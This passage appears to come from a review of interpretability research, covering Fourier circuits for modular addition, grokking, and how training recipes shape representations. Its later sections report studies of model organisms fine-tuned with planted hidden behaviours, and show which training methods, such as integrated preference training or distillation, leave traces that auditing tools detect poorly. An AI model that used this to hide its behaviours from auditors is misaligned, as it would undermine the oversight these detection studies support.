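$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

Attention heads can compute such products because a head multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight that depends on the input. Two of the four heads did this, each for a single frequency. The other two mainly strengthened the representations of the numbers, and the MLP block completed the calculation.

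The last step compares the result with the angle $C = 2\pi kc/p$ of every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

This needs no further products of activations, since $\cos C$ and $\sin C$ are constants that the final weights can store. The network adds the results for several frequencies, so apart from a separate coefficient for each frequency, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

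If $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the sum is 8, so the correct answer is 1. With $k = 1$, the number 3 has a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of 0.434, and the number 5 has a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of −0.975. From the identities, the sum has a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of 0.782, the same as the number 1. The answer 1 scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.623. Adding two more frequencies clearly separates 1 from its neighbours.

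| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With $p = 113$ there are 56 different frequencies, and the network in the main experiment used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A few are enough to single out the correct answer, because a wrong answer that scores well with one frequency can score badly with another. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with frequency 14, almost as much as the correct answer, but −0.990 with frequency 35.

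### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found that cosines and sines of the five frequencies reproduce the map from the MLP neurons to the answer scores with less than 0.55% error. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the cosines and sines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. The score formula, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.44 million scores over all pairs and answers.

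Nanda and colleagues also removed these frequencies, because a close fit does not prove that the network uses them. Removing any one of the five from the scores increased the loss significantly. Removing almost everything else reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

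The task has so few possible inputs that an investigator can check this explanation on all of them.

The other four seeds produced the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. None of the frequencies appeared in more than two of the five runs. In this experiment, the architecture, data and optimiser were enough to determine the algorithm, and the seed determined which frequencies it used.

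### The circuit forms before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They calculated the restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the scores, and the excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on its training pairs. Removing the frequencies should do little harm to a network that has memorised its training pairs, but one that relies on the circuit should perform much worse on them.

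In the first 1,400 steps, the excluded loss fell together with the training loss, so the network was memorising. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the circuit gradually took over from the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only after that, when weight decay removed the remains of the memorised solution between about steps 9,400 and 14,000. Before the jump, the network did better on the test pairs when Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies, which suggests that the circuit largely worked by then but the remaining memorisation was obscuring its effect.

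These measures rely on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

Their tentative explanation of grokking is that memorising more training pairs takes larger weights, while the weights the circuit needs stay the same size however many pairs there are. With enough data, weight decay therefore favours the circuit. Results for other values of $p$ fit this explanation. With $p = 53$, where 30% of the pairs is about 840, the network did not generalise until they raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. With $p = 401$, where 30% is about 48,000, the network generalised from the start. According to *Understanding AI from the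 Inside*, Varma and colleagues later used the idea of two competing circuits to predict new effects, which they then confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise.

But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, produced grokking in a simpler network with plain gradient descent and no regularisation. Grokking does not require a Fourier circuit either. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. An investigator can therefore learn little about the underlying mechanism from a late jump in accuracy, and has to look for it in the weights.

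### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the name "clock algorithm" for the method that Nanda and colleagues found. They trained transformers with $p = 59$ and found that a small change in architecture could lead to a different algorithm. One network had ordinary attention and used the clock algorithm. In another, they held the attention weights constant across inputs, which removed the easiest way to multiply. This network also placed the numbers on circles and answered every pair correctly, but it used a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

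A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle to get their midpoint. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can compute.

The disadvantage is that the midpoint of two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The score at each frequency becomes

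$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\,\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

In the example with $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the correct answer for 3 and 5 now scores 0.623 instead of 1. For 1 and 4, which are almost opposite each other on the circle, it scores only 0.223. Using several frequencies compensates for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. With all three frequencies, the correct answer for 3 and 5 scores 1.75 and the best wrong answer scores 0.22.

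The extra factor lets an investigator tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores. The clock formula explained about 75%, although the network did not use the clock. An investigator who knew only about the clock might have accepted the clock formula as an imperfect match.

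To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues added a hyperparameter that blends fixed attention with ordinary attention. As they increased the share of ordinary attention, networks of a fixed width switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched only at a larger share. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may combine both algorithms, using one on some circles and the other on the rest.

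Many other networks seemed to use neither. Of the transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular representations, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two, three or four layers. The test requires the four main components of the representation to be almost pure waves, so some of the networks that failed may use less pure waves. But others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these calculate the answer.

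Among the networks they trained with weight decay, Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Fourier algorithm in every one that generalised. The result seemed general for small transformers because they varied the amount of data, the number of layers and $p$, though it may hold only for the training setups they tried.

### Weights that solve the task

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. Each neuron has a weight $u_a$ for every value of the first number, a weight $v_b$ for every value of the second and a weight $w_c$ for every answer. It adds $(u_a + v_b)^2\,w_c$ to the score of answer $c$. Squaring supplies the products that the algorithm needs:

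$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2A + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$$

Gromov used this to write down weights that solve modular addition:

$$u_a = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p} + \varphi_u\right), \quad v_b = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k b}{p} + \varphi_v\right), \quad w_c = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k c}{p} + \varphi_w\right)$$

Every neuron has one frequency and its own random phases, which satisfy $\varphi_u + \varphi_v = \varphi_w$. This condition removes the phases from the useful term, $\cos(A+B-C)$, so that term has the same sign in every neuron and adds up. The other terms keep their random phases, so they mostly cancel out when summed over many neurons.

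Gromov derived that these weights solve the task with increasing accuracy as the network gets wider, but the evidence that training finds them is experimental. After training with plain gradient descent or AdamW, the weights were periodic and their phases came close to satisfying the condition. The trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random phases do.

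### Why training might prefer single frequencies

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derived this structure from the maximum margin for the same kind of network. It showed that a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, in which each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in $u$, $v$ and $w$.

This favours neurons that specialise in one frequency. Suppose a neuron with a fixed total of squared weights contributes 1 when the whole total is in one frequency. If the total is split equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and each product of three strengths by a factor of 2.83, so the two terms add up to only 0.71.

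Morwani and colleagues proved that in every maximum-margin network with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, each neuron has a single frequency and the neurons' phases obey Gromov's condition. They also mention weights that fit every pair without this structure, but with a smaller margin.

The proof assumes that training reaches the maximum margin. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that describes the best possible weights under very weak regularisation but does not guarantee that gradient descent finds them. Lyu and Li showed that, for networks with hidden layers, the general theory guarantees only a stationary point. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, though, trained networks approached the predicted margin.

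They also assume an unusual measure of weight size, which sums the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors instead of the squares. When they trained a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the main frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power in a neuron's input weights, instead of nearly all.

The theorem covers training on all $p^2$ pairs, so there are no unseen pairs to generalise to. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) derives a bound on test error for training on only some of the pairs. The bound shrinks as the number of training pairs grows relative to $p$, and as the normalised margin grows.

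According to the theorem, a maximum-margin network uses every frequency, but Nanda and colleagues' main transformer used five of 56. A lack of neurons doesn't explain the difference, since the theorem requires 448 for $p = 113$ and the transformer's MLP block has 512. The theorem covers a different architecture, so this doesn't contradict it, but it shows that the result cannot simply be carried over to transformers.

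### Following the weights through training

Other theorists have tried to derive how training proceeds as well as where it ends. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first all the neurons are "dormant", meaning that they have almost no effect on the output and therefore do not influence each other. Each one slowly grows and turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. Once a neuron has grown enough to affect the output noticeably, the loss drops quickly, and the neurons that are still dormant repeat the process with the error that is left. The loss therefore alternates between plateaus and quick drops, as it does in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks.

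To apply this to modular addition, Kunin and colleagues made the task slightly more general. They represented the number $a$ by a fixed pattern of $p$ values shifted $a$ places around a circle. The network had to output the same pattern shifted $a + b$ places. Some frequencies can be stronger than others in this pattern, and Kunin and colleagues derived that the network learns the strongest first.

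In one experiment, $p$ was 20 and the pattern contained three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the formula, the loss should start at 6.56 and then drop to 1.56, 0.31 and finally zero. Gradient descent learned the three frequencies in the predicted order and closely followed a numerical simulation of the theory.

The derivation assumes squared-error loss, infinitely small steps and training on all pairs, so it does not explain the delay in grokking. It also assumes that all neurons for one frequency become active at the same moment, which makes the calculation manageable. Kunin and colleagues' proof that their approximation agrees with gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, which are much simpler.

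With the usual encoding, in which the pattern is a single 1 followed by zeros, all frequencies are equally strong. The theory then can't use strength to predict which frequency is learned first, so that must depend on the initial weights. This is consistent with what Nanda and colleagues saw when they changed the seed.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) helps explain how the initial weights might do so. In the network it analyses, each neuron applies the same input weights to both numbers. If these weights contain a frequency with amplitude $\alpha$ and phase $\varphi$, gradient flow pushes the neuron's output weights towards a wave with the same frequency and phase $2\varphi$, with a strength proportional to $\alpha^2$. A frequency that starts with a larger amplitude therefore gets a stronger push. The phase $2\varphi$ is the one that Gromov's condition requires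 when $\varphi_u$ and $\varphi_v$ are equal.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each neuron in a two-layer network almost surely converges to a single frequency from random initial weights. For modular addition and similar tasks, it also shows that the neurons spread evenly over all the frequencies, with uniformly random phases. Gromov had to assume random phases, but here they follow from the training recipe. The proof is for a version of gradient flow that constrains the weights.

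*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the question to networks that must combine longer sequences of elements. It derives that networks acquire Fourier features one after another, in order of importance, and examines how this process scales with sequence length in architectures that work step by step or in parallel. It also cites a 2024 explanation by Yuandong Tian based on a simplicity bias of gradient descent. Tian's later paper, *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), studies how features emerge during grokking.

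Nanda and colleagues trained a network with attention and ReLU neurons, using AdamW and 30% of the pairs. None of the derivations described in detail here covers that setup. The explanation from the weights and the explanations from training therefore apply to different networks, though these networks have much the same features.

### How much depends on symmetry

All of these derivations use the symmetry of modular addition. Increasing $a$ by 1 always moves the answer by 1, whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so no number has a special role. Waves suit this symmetry because moving a wave by one place changes only its phase. The symmetry also simplifies the mathematics, since Morwani and colleagues could give every pair equal importance, and Kunin and colleagues could treat each frequency separately because frequencies do not interfere with one another.

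Theorists can extend the results to other tasks with a similar symmetry. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. For a general group, irreducible representations replace frequencies. These are the simplest ways of writing the operations as matrices. Morwani and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for some groups, including the rearrangements of up to five objects.

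Multiplication modulo a prime has the same symmetry in a less obvious form. With $p = 7$, the successive powers of 3 leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Multiplying 2 by 4 then means multiplying $3^2$ by $3^4$, which is done by adding the exponents. Gromov's networks learned multiplication although he had no formula for the weights, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied one.

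Functions that mix addition and multiplication are harder to learn. On $a^2 + b^2 + ab$, Gromov's network reached about 97% test accuracy, and 100% only after training on more than 95% of the pairs. On $a^3 + ab^2 + b$, test accuracy never rose above 1%, even with 90% of the pairs in the training set. Gromov could not say how to predict which functions a given architecture will learn. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes a way to classify them, but only as a hypothesis.

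Symmetry may also explain why this network was easier to understand than a much smaller one. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has more than 500 times as many weights as the 432-weight network that ARC could not fully explain. ARC's standard of explanation is stricter, but symmetry also made Nanda and colleagues' task easier. Once they had noticed the periodic patterns, they could use Fourier analysis to list all 56 frequencies they needed to check. Photographs have some symmetry too, since a cow is still a cow if it moves to the left of the picture, but this doesn't provide a list of the features that distinguish a cow from a horse.

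## How the training method changes what an analysis can find

The clock and pizza networks gave the same answers by different methods because their architectures differed. Networks with the same architecture can also give the same answers with different internals, and which internals an investigator finds depends on the rest of the training setup.

### A trace of the starting weights

Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight $p$ and the result by a second weight $q$, like one component of Saxe and colleagues' linear network. If an input of 1 should give an output of 6 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(6-pq)^2$, their equations apply with $s = 6$ and $T = 1$. Under gradient flow, $p^2$ and $q^2$ both change at the rate $2pq\,(6-pq)$, so

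$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(p^2 - q^2\right) = 0$$

The difference between the squares of the two weights is a conserved quantity, meaning that it keeps its initial value throughout training. If both weights start at 0.01, they stay equal and end at 2.45. If they start at 3 and 0, the difference stays at 9, and they end at 3.46 and 1.73. Both trained networks multiply their input by 6.

Suppose a network contains two of these pairs, each with its own input and output. The first pair starts at (3, 0) and the second at (0.01, 0.01). After training, the network multiplies each input by 6, but $p^2$ is 12 in the first pair and 6 in the second. If the inputs vary equally, the first pair accounts for two thirds of the variance in the hidden activations. An investigator might conclude that the first input is more important to the network, but the difference in variance comes entirely from the starting weights.

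The values of $p$ and $q$ also affect what happens if training resumes. The output changes at a rate of $p^2 + q^2$ times the remaining error, and this sum is 15 for the pair that started at (3, 0) and 12 for the other. If the target rises from 6 to 7, the first pair's output initially approaches the new target 25% faster.

Other parts of the training recipe can erase this trace. If weight decay shrinks each weight at a rate $\lambda$, the difference between the squares shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the weights gradually become equal in size. Ordinary gradient descent also reduces the difference slightly, because its steps are finite. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step from (3, 0) reduces it by 0.36%.

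### How much the function leaves open

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every setting of the weights that minimises the error of a two-layer linear network, without assuming anything about how training finds them. They started from the fact that, for any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, since $Q$ cancels. Unlike a rotation, $Q$ can stretch the hidden layer, which changes how similar the inputs' hidden representations are to each other.

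A network's hidden representations can vary greatly without changing its outputs. In one example, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arrange its hidden representations of the items in the shape of an elephant. The outputs remain correct, although the similarities between the representations are unrelated to the hierarchy.

The freedom mostly disappears if the weights also have to be small. All solutions with the smallest total of squared weights have the same table of similarities, which the training data determine. In the two-weight example, the equal weights give the smallest possible total, 12, while 3.46 and 1.73 give 15. Small starting weights and weight decay both favour a smaller total.

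Braun and colleagues then looked for practical requirements that would force a network to have such a representation. Robustness to noise in the weights restricts the representation. Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to $p$ and $q$ raises the expected squared error by about $\sigma^2(p^2+q^2)$, which is $12\sigma^2$ for the equal weights and $15\sigma^2$ for the unequal ones. This restriction could be one reason why separately trained networks sometimes develop similar representations. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not restrict the representation, because both depend only on the function the network computes.

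A common test in neuroscience measures how well the activations of one system predict those of another. When Braun and colleagues ran this test on their linear networks, the score depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Other changes preserved the outputs exactly, such as adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero.

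The elephants show that a network's representation can be disguised, but someone added them deliberately. After ordinary training from small weights, the digit network's representation reflected its task. For an investigator, it matters more how much representations vary when nobody is trying to disguise them.

### Features that take up more of the representation

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features at once and compared how strongly each was represented in the activations. In the simplest experiment, a network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. One output had to copy a single input. The other had to indicate whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which is much harder to learn. By the end of training, both outputs were correct on all the held-out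 examples.

The researchers measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer they could predict from each feature's value. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. The variance it explained kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

Variance can be a poor guide to what a network computes. Suppose an easy feature shifts the activations by ±2 along one direction, and a hard feature shifts them by ±0.5 along a perpendicular direction. The next layer can read both features without error, but the easy one accounts for 94% of the variance. In the actual network, a plot of the activations along the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one, so an investigator who relied on this plot would miss half of what the network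 does.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both representations. For each feature, they took the average difference in activations between inputs that had it and inputs that did not, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This could flip the output for that feature without affecting the output for the other. The hard feature's output flipped with a smaller change.

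Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. As in the exclusive-or network, different ways of computing the same answer produce different intermediate activations. To include all these intermediate steps, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant inputs. With this measure, the gap vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, but remained large when it had learned both features together.

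*Representation biases* (2025) gives the same explanation and points to work that found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network computed both perfectly. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally took up more of the representation.

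These biases change with the architecture and the optimiser, so an investigator cannot correct for them with a simple rule. In one experiment with images, convolutional networks without shortcut connections between layers represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly. ResNets, which have such connections, represented shape most strongly, although shape took them longest to learn. With three objects in each image, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. In the network with 32 inputs, combining Adam with moderate dropout even gave the hard feature a slight advantage, but only at the end of training.

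### Two networks that draw the same picture

These experiments changed the order of learning or the data but still used gradient-based training. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, made a more drastic comparison, using networks from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Researchers can therefore draw every hidden neuron's activation as a picture and see the network's entire representation.

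Kumar and colleagues used SGD to train a network to produce the same image of a skull as an evolved network from Picbreeder. The outputs were effectively identical, but the hidden neurons were very different. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a picture of a butterfly. The network trained by gradient descent has asymmetric, finely broken-up activation patterns that don't correspond to the butterfly's main parts, while the evolved network is much more regular. Small changes to the weights of Picbreeder networks tend to produce meaningful variations on the picture, whereas changes to the SGD networks produce incoherent ones. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder networks' representations unified and factored, and those of the SGD networks fractured and entangled.

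This comparison doesn't show that SGD generally produces fractured representations, because the networks differ in much more than the update rule. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target, and over many generations they kept pictures whose variations appealed to them. The SGD network was trained to copy one finished picture, so nothing rewarded it for, say, drawing both eyes with the same neurons. Training on thousands of skull pictures might have done so. The result also may not apply to language models, which are very different from a network that draws a single picture.

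Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work that found factored representations to be common on Picbreeder, which makes it less likely that the evolved networks chosen for the study were unusually tidy.

The pairs still show clearly that networks with equal outputs can have different internals, and the difference may have practical consequences. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the pairs to argue that the factored networks are better at keeping what they have already learned when they learn something new.

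### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

To test whether a method can reveal what a language model has learned, researchers need a model whose learned behaviour they already know. They often make one, called a model organism, by fine-tuning an existing model on examples of one unusual behaviour. They then give it to an investigator who does not know what the behaviour is.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can make the test too easy. They examined 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Some had been trained to treat false claims as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Others gave harmful advice, played a game with a secret word, or had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

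The method compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Both versions read the first few words of 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. At each of the first five positions $j$, the investigator subtracts the activations in the middle layer and averages the result over all the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{ij}^{\text{after}} - h_{ij}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

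The investigator can then list the words that $\bar\delta_j$ makes more likely. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top word was "culinary". Steering, which means adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the activations while the model writes, produced text much like the fine-tuning data. With steering, the same model began to write about baking methods when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

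An automated investigator based on GPT-5 received these activation results and could send five prompts to the two versions of the model. It identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this on three models by replacing each model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with their values from before fine-tuning. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma, became slightly worse on ordinary text, but it also did so when they replaced its activations along unrelated directions. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns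 a language model into a chatbot, left little or no readable trace.

Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data reduced the traces significantly, even at one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples. With equal amounts of both, the automated investigator no longer reliably identified even the general subject. However, some models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the reduction may have come from weaker learning rather than better concealment.

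### Equal behaviour from seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations by comparing models that show a behaviour about equally often. They planted one of three harmless behaviours in each model: repeating false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when discussing military subjects. The base models were versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about 1 billion weights.

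The researchers trained each behaviour into each base model in seven ways. Transcript training uses example conversations that show the behaviour. Document training uses texts, such as news articles, that express it indirectly. Preference training uses pairs of responses to teach the model to favour the one with the behaviour. The researchers applied each of these three methods to a finished model, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh method, they changed or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 response pairs in OLMo's original preference training and ran that whole stage again. This integrated version is closer to how a model might pick up an unwanted behaviour by accident.

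Two base models, three behaviours and seven methods give 42 models. Another 14 repeated the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five repeated the OLMo submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until models trained for the same behaviour showed it at similar rates on relevant prompts. For OLMo, the rates were roughly 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. Most models were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. On unrelated prompts, the behaviours appeared in 0.14% of responses on average. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents from the main results, because an investigator could often guess the behaviour of the OLMo versions from ordinary outputs.

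They tested four analysis methods. Steering worked much as in the study by Minder and colleagues. The logit lens translates activations into words by applying the model's final matrix to them, and the Jacobian lens adds a correction for how representations change between layers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the main experiments, all four methods used the difference between a model's activations and those of an earlier version without the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders were left out because they gave too little signal.

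The following table shows the OLMo submarine models. The last column gives the average probability that the logit lens assigns, in the last layer, to words related to the behaviour.

| Training method | Responses with the behaviour | Probability of related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference training with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference training alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
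| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often than the model trained only on transcripts, but its trace in the last layer is a twentieth as strong.

The methods ranked differently for other behaviours. For Italian food, the last layer gave related words a probability of about 1% after preference training with unrelated data and 0.02% after training on transcripts alone, the reverse of the order in the table. The rankings for Italian food were similar whether the base model was OLMo or Gemma, but the rankings for the cake facts differed substantially between the two.

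The most consistent result among the directly trained models was that the integrated version was hard to interpret. Activation oracles and steering scored lowest or second-lowest on it in nearly every comparison, although the logit lens did better on the integrated model for Italian food.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect once the behaviours were equally strong. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it substantially lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues reported a consistent reduction, but the two studies used different analysis methods and amounts of training, so matching the strength of the behaviour may not fully explain the difference. Matching can also change how many examples of the behaviour a model is trained on. With preference training, the OLMo cake model needed about 6,750 relevant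 pairs when half of its data were unrelated, and about 2,700 when none were.

Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were also generally harder to read than those trained on rewritten examples from existing datasets. The order of the data mattered little, and the three versions of each cake model gave similar scores. However, the cake behaviour was hard to detect with most methods, so its scores had little room to vary. Szablewski and colleagues did not test the effect of data order on the other behaviours.

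### Students that hide the behaviour better

Szablewski and colleagues also produced 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's responses. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, and the researchers matched the two on how often they showed the behaviour. With activation oracles, an investigator identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of the trained models and 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models.

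The teacher's own training affected the result. Students averaged 28.9% if their teacher was trained on transcripts, 21.7% if it was trained on documents, and 5.6% if it had preference training. The students in the last group were at least as hard to read as the integrated models, which averaged 10.8%, and took much less computation to produce.

One possible explanation is that the original fine-tuning data have an unnatural style that leaves its own trace. The student is trained only on the teacher's ordinary writing, so it learns the behaviour without the style. But this does not easily explain the results for students whose teachers were instructed in the prompt to show the behaviour, without any training. Those teachers' responses should also have lacked the style, yet their students scored much higher with activation oracles than students of trained teachers did. The comparison is confounded,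 because some of these students also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary outputs. The results do at least show that distillation does not always make a behaviour harder to find.

### What success on a model organism establishes

These studies are mainly about whether model organisms are a valid test of analysis methods. The test is useful if a method that succeeds on it would also succeed on the models researchers worry about. When a method identifies a model trained only on submarine transcripts, it may be detecting the behaviour or the effects of training on such narrow data. Matching models on how often they show the behaviour can't tell us which, but changing the training method can.

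If a method succeeds on a network trained with one recipe, it may still fail on a network that behaves the same way but was trained with another. Failure on one network does not imply failure on the other either, as the submarine models show. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on models from several recipes, including distilled models, and reporting how often each model shows the behaviour.

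The results do not show that analysis methods fail on large models. OLMo and Gemma, at about 1 billion weights, are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as strategic deception. Minder and colleagues found readable traces in models as large as 32 billion weights, but did not compare training methods at equal behavioural strength. Language models did much of the judging in both studies, which adds noise.

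The behaviours were harmless, and researchers had planted all of them. A behaviour that emerges over the whole of training could leave a weaker or more scattered trace. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, but even their integrated method changed only one late stage, so this remains untested. The strongest results also depended on comparing the model with an earlier version. When nobody planted the behaviour, an investigator may not know which earlier version to use, or may not have access to one.

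## What checkpoints and training data add to an analysis

The methods that found planted behaviours mostly compared a model with an earlier version of itself. This comparison is possible for any network whose checkpoints were saved, but researchers disagree about how much checkpoints add to an analysis of the finished weights.

### Leftovers from earlier in training

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who examine only the final network are prone to just-so stories. They find an interpretable pattern and assume that the network needs it. But the pattern may have mattered only earlier in training and now be a leftover, like the human tailbone. In her other example, Europeans believed for centuries that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was honouring a guest, and they recognised that the bird was being tricked only once they had an account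 of how the cuckoo evolved.

Quanta Magazine's 2025 interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* describes an example from image classifiers. Many classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, the classifiers performed better. This shows that a network can perform well without selective neurons, but a network that has them may still be using them.

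Saphra argues that removing a component from the final network is an unreliable test of whether the network uses it, because the removal can do damage for other reasons. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by 3, and two leftover components add $2x$ and subtract $2x$. Removing one leaves $x$ and removing the other leaves $5x$, so each looks essential, but removing both changes nothing. Since the weights determine what the network computes, an investigator could discover this from the weights alone by testing components in pairs. However, a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs. A checkpoint from when one component appeared and began to cancel the other would help the investigator choose which pair to test.

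Saphra acknowledges that gradient descent is not literally evolution. Natural selection acts on a population of organisms that vary at random, while gradient descent changes a single network in a calculated direction. This difference affects how long useless structures last. A tailbone does its owner little harm, so selection hardly acts on it. Weight decay shrinks every weight that the loss does not maintain, and in the modular addition network it removed the memorised solution within a few thousand steps. Useless structures are therefore probably less common in networks trained with strong weight decay. The analogy also understates what researchers can do, because they can rerun training with one change, which biologists cannot do with evolution.

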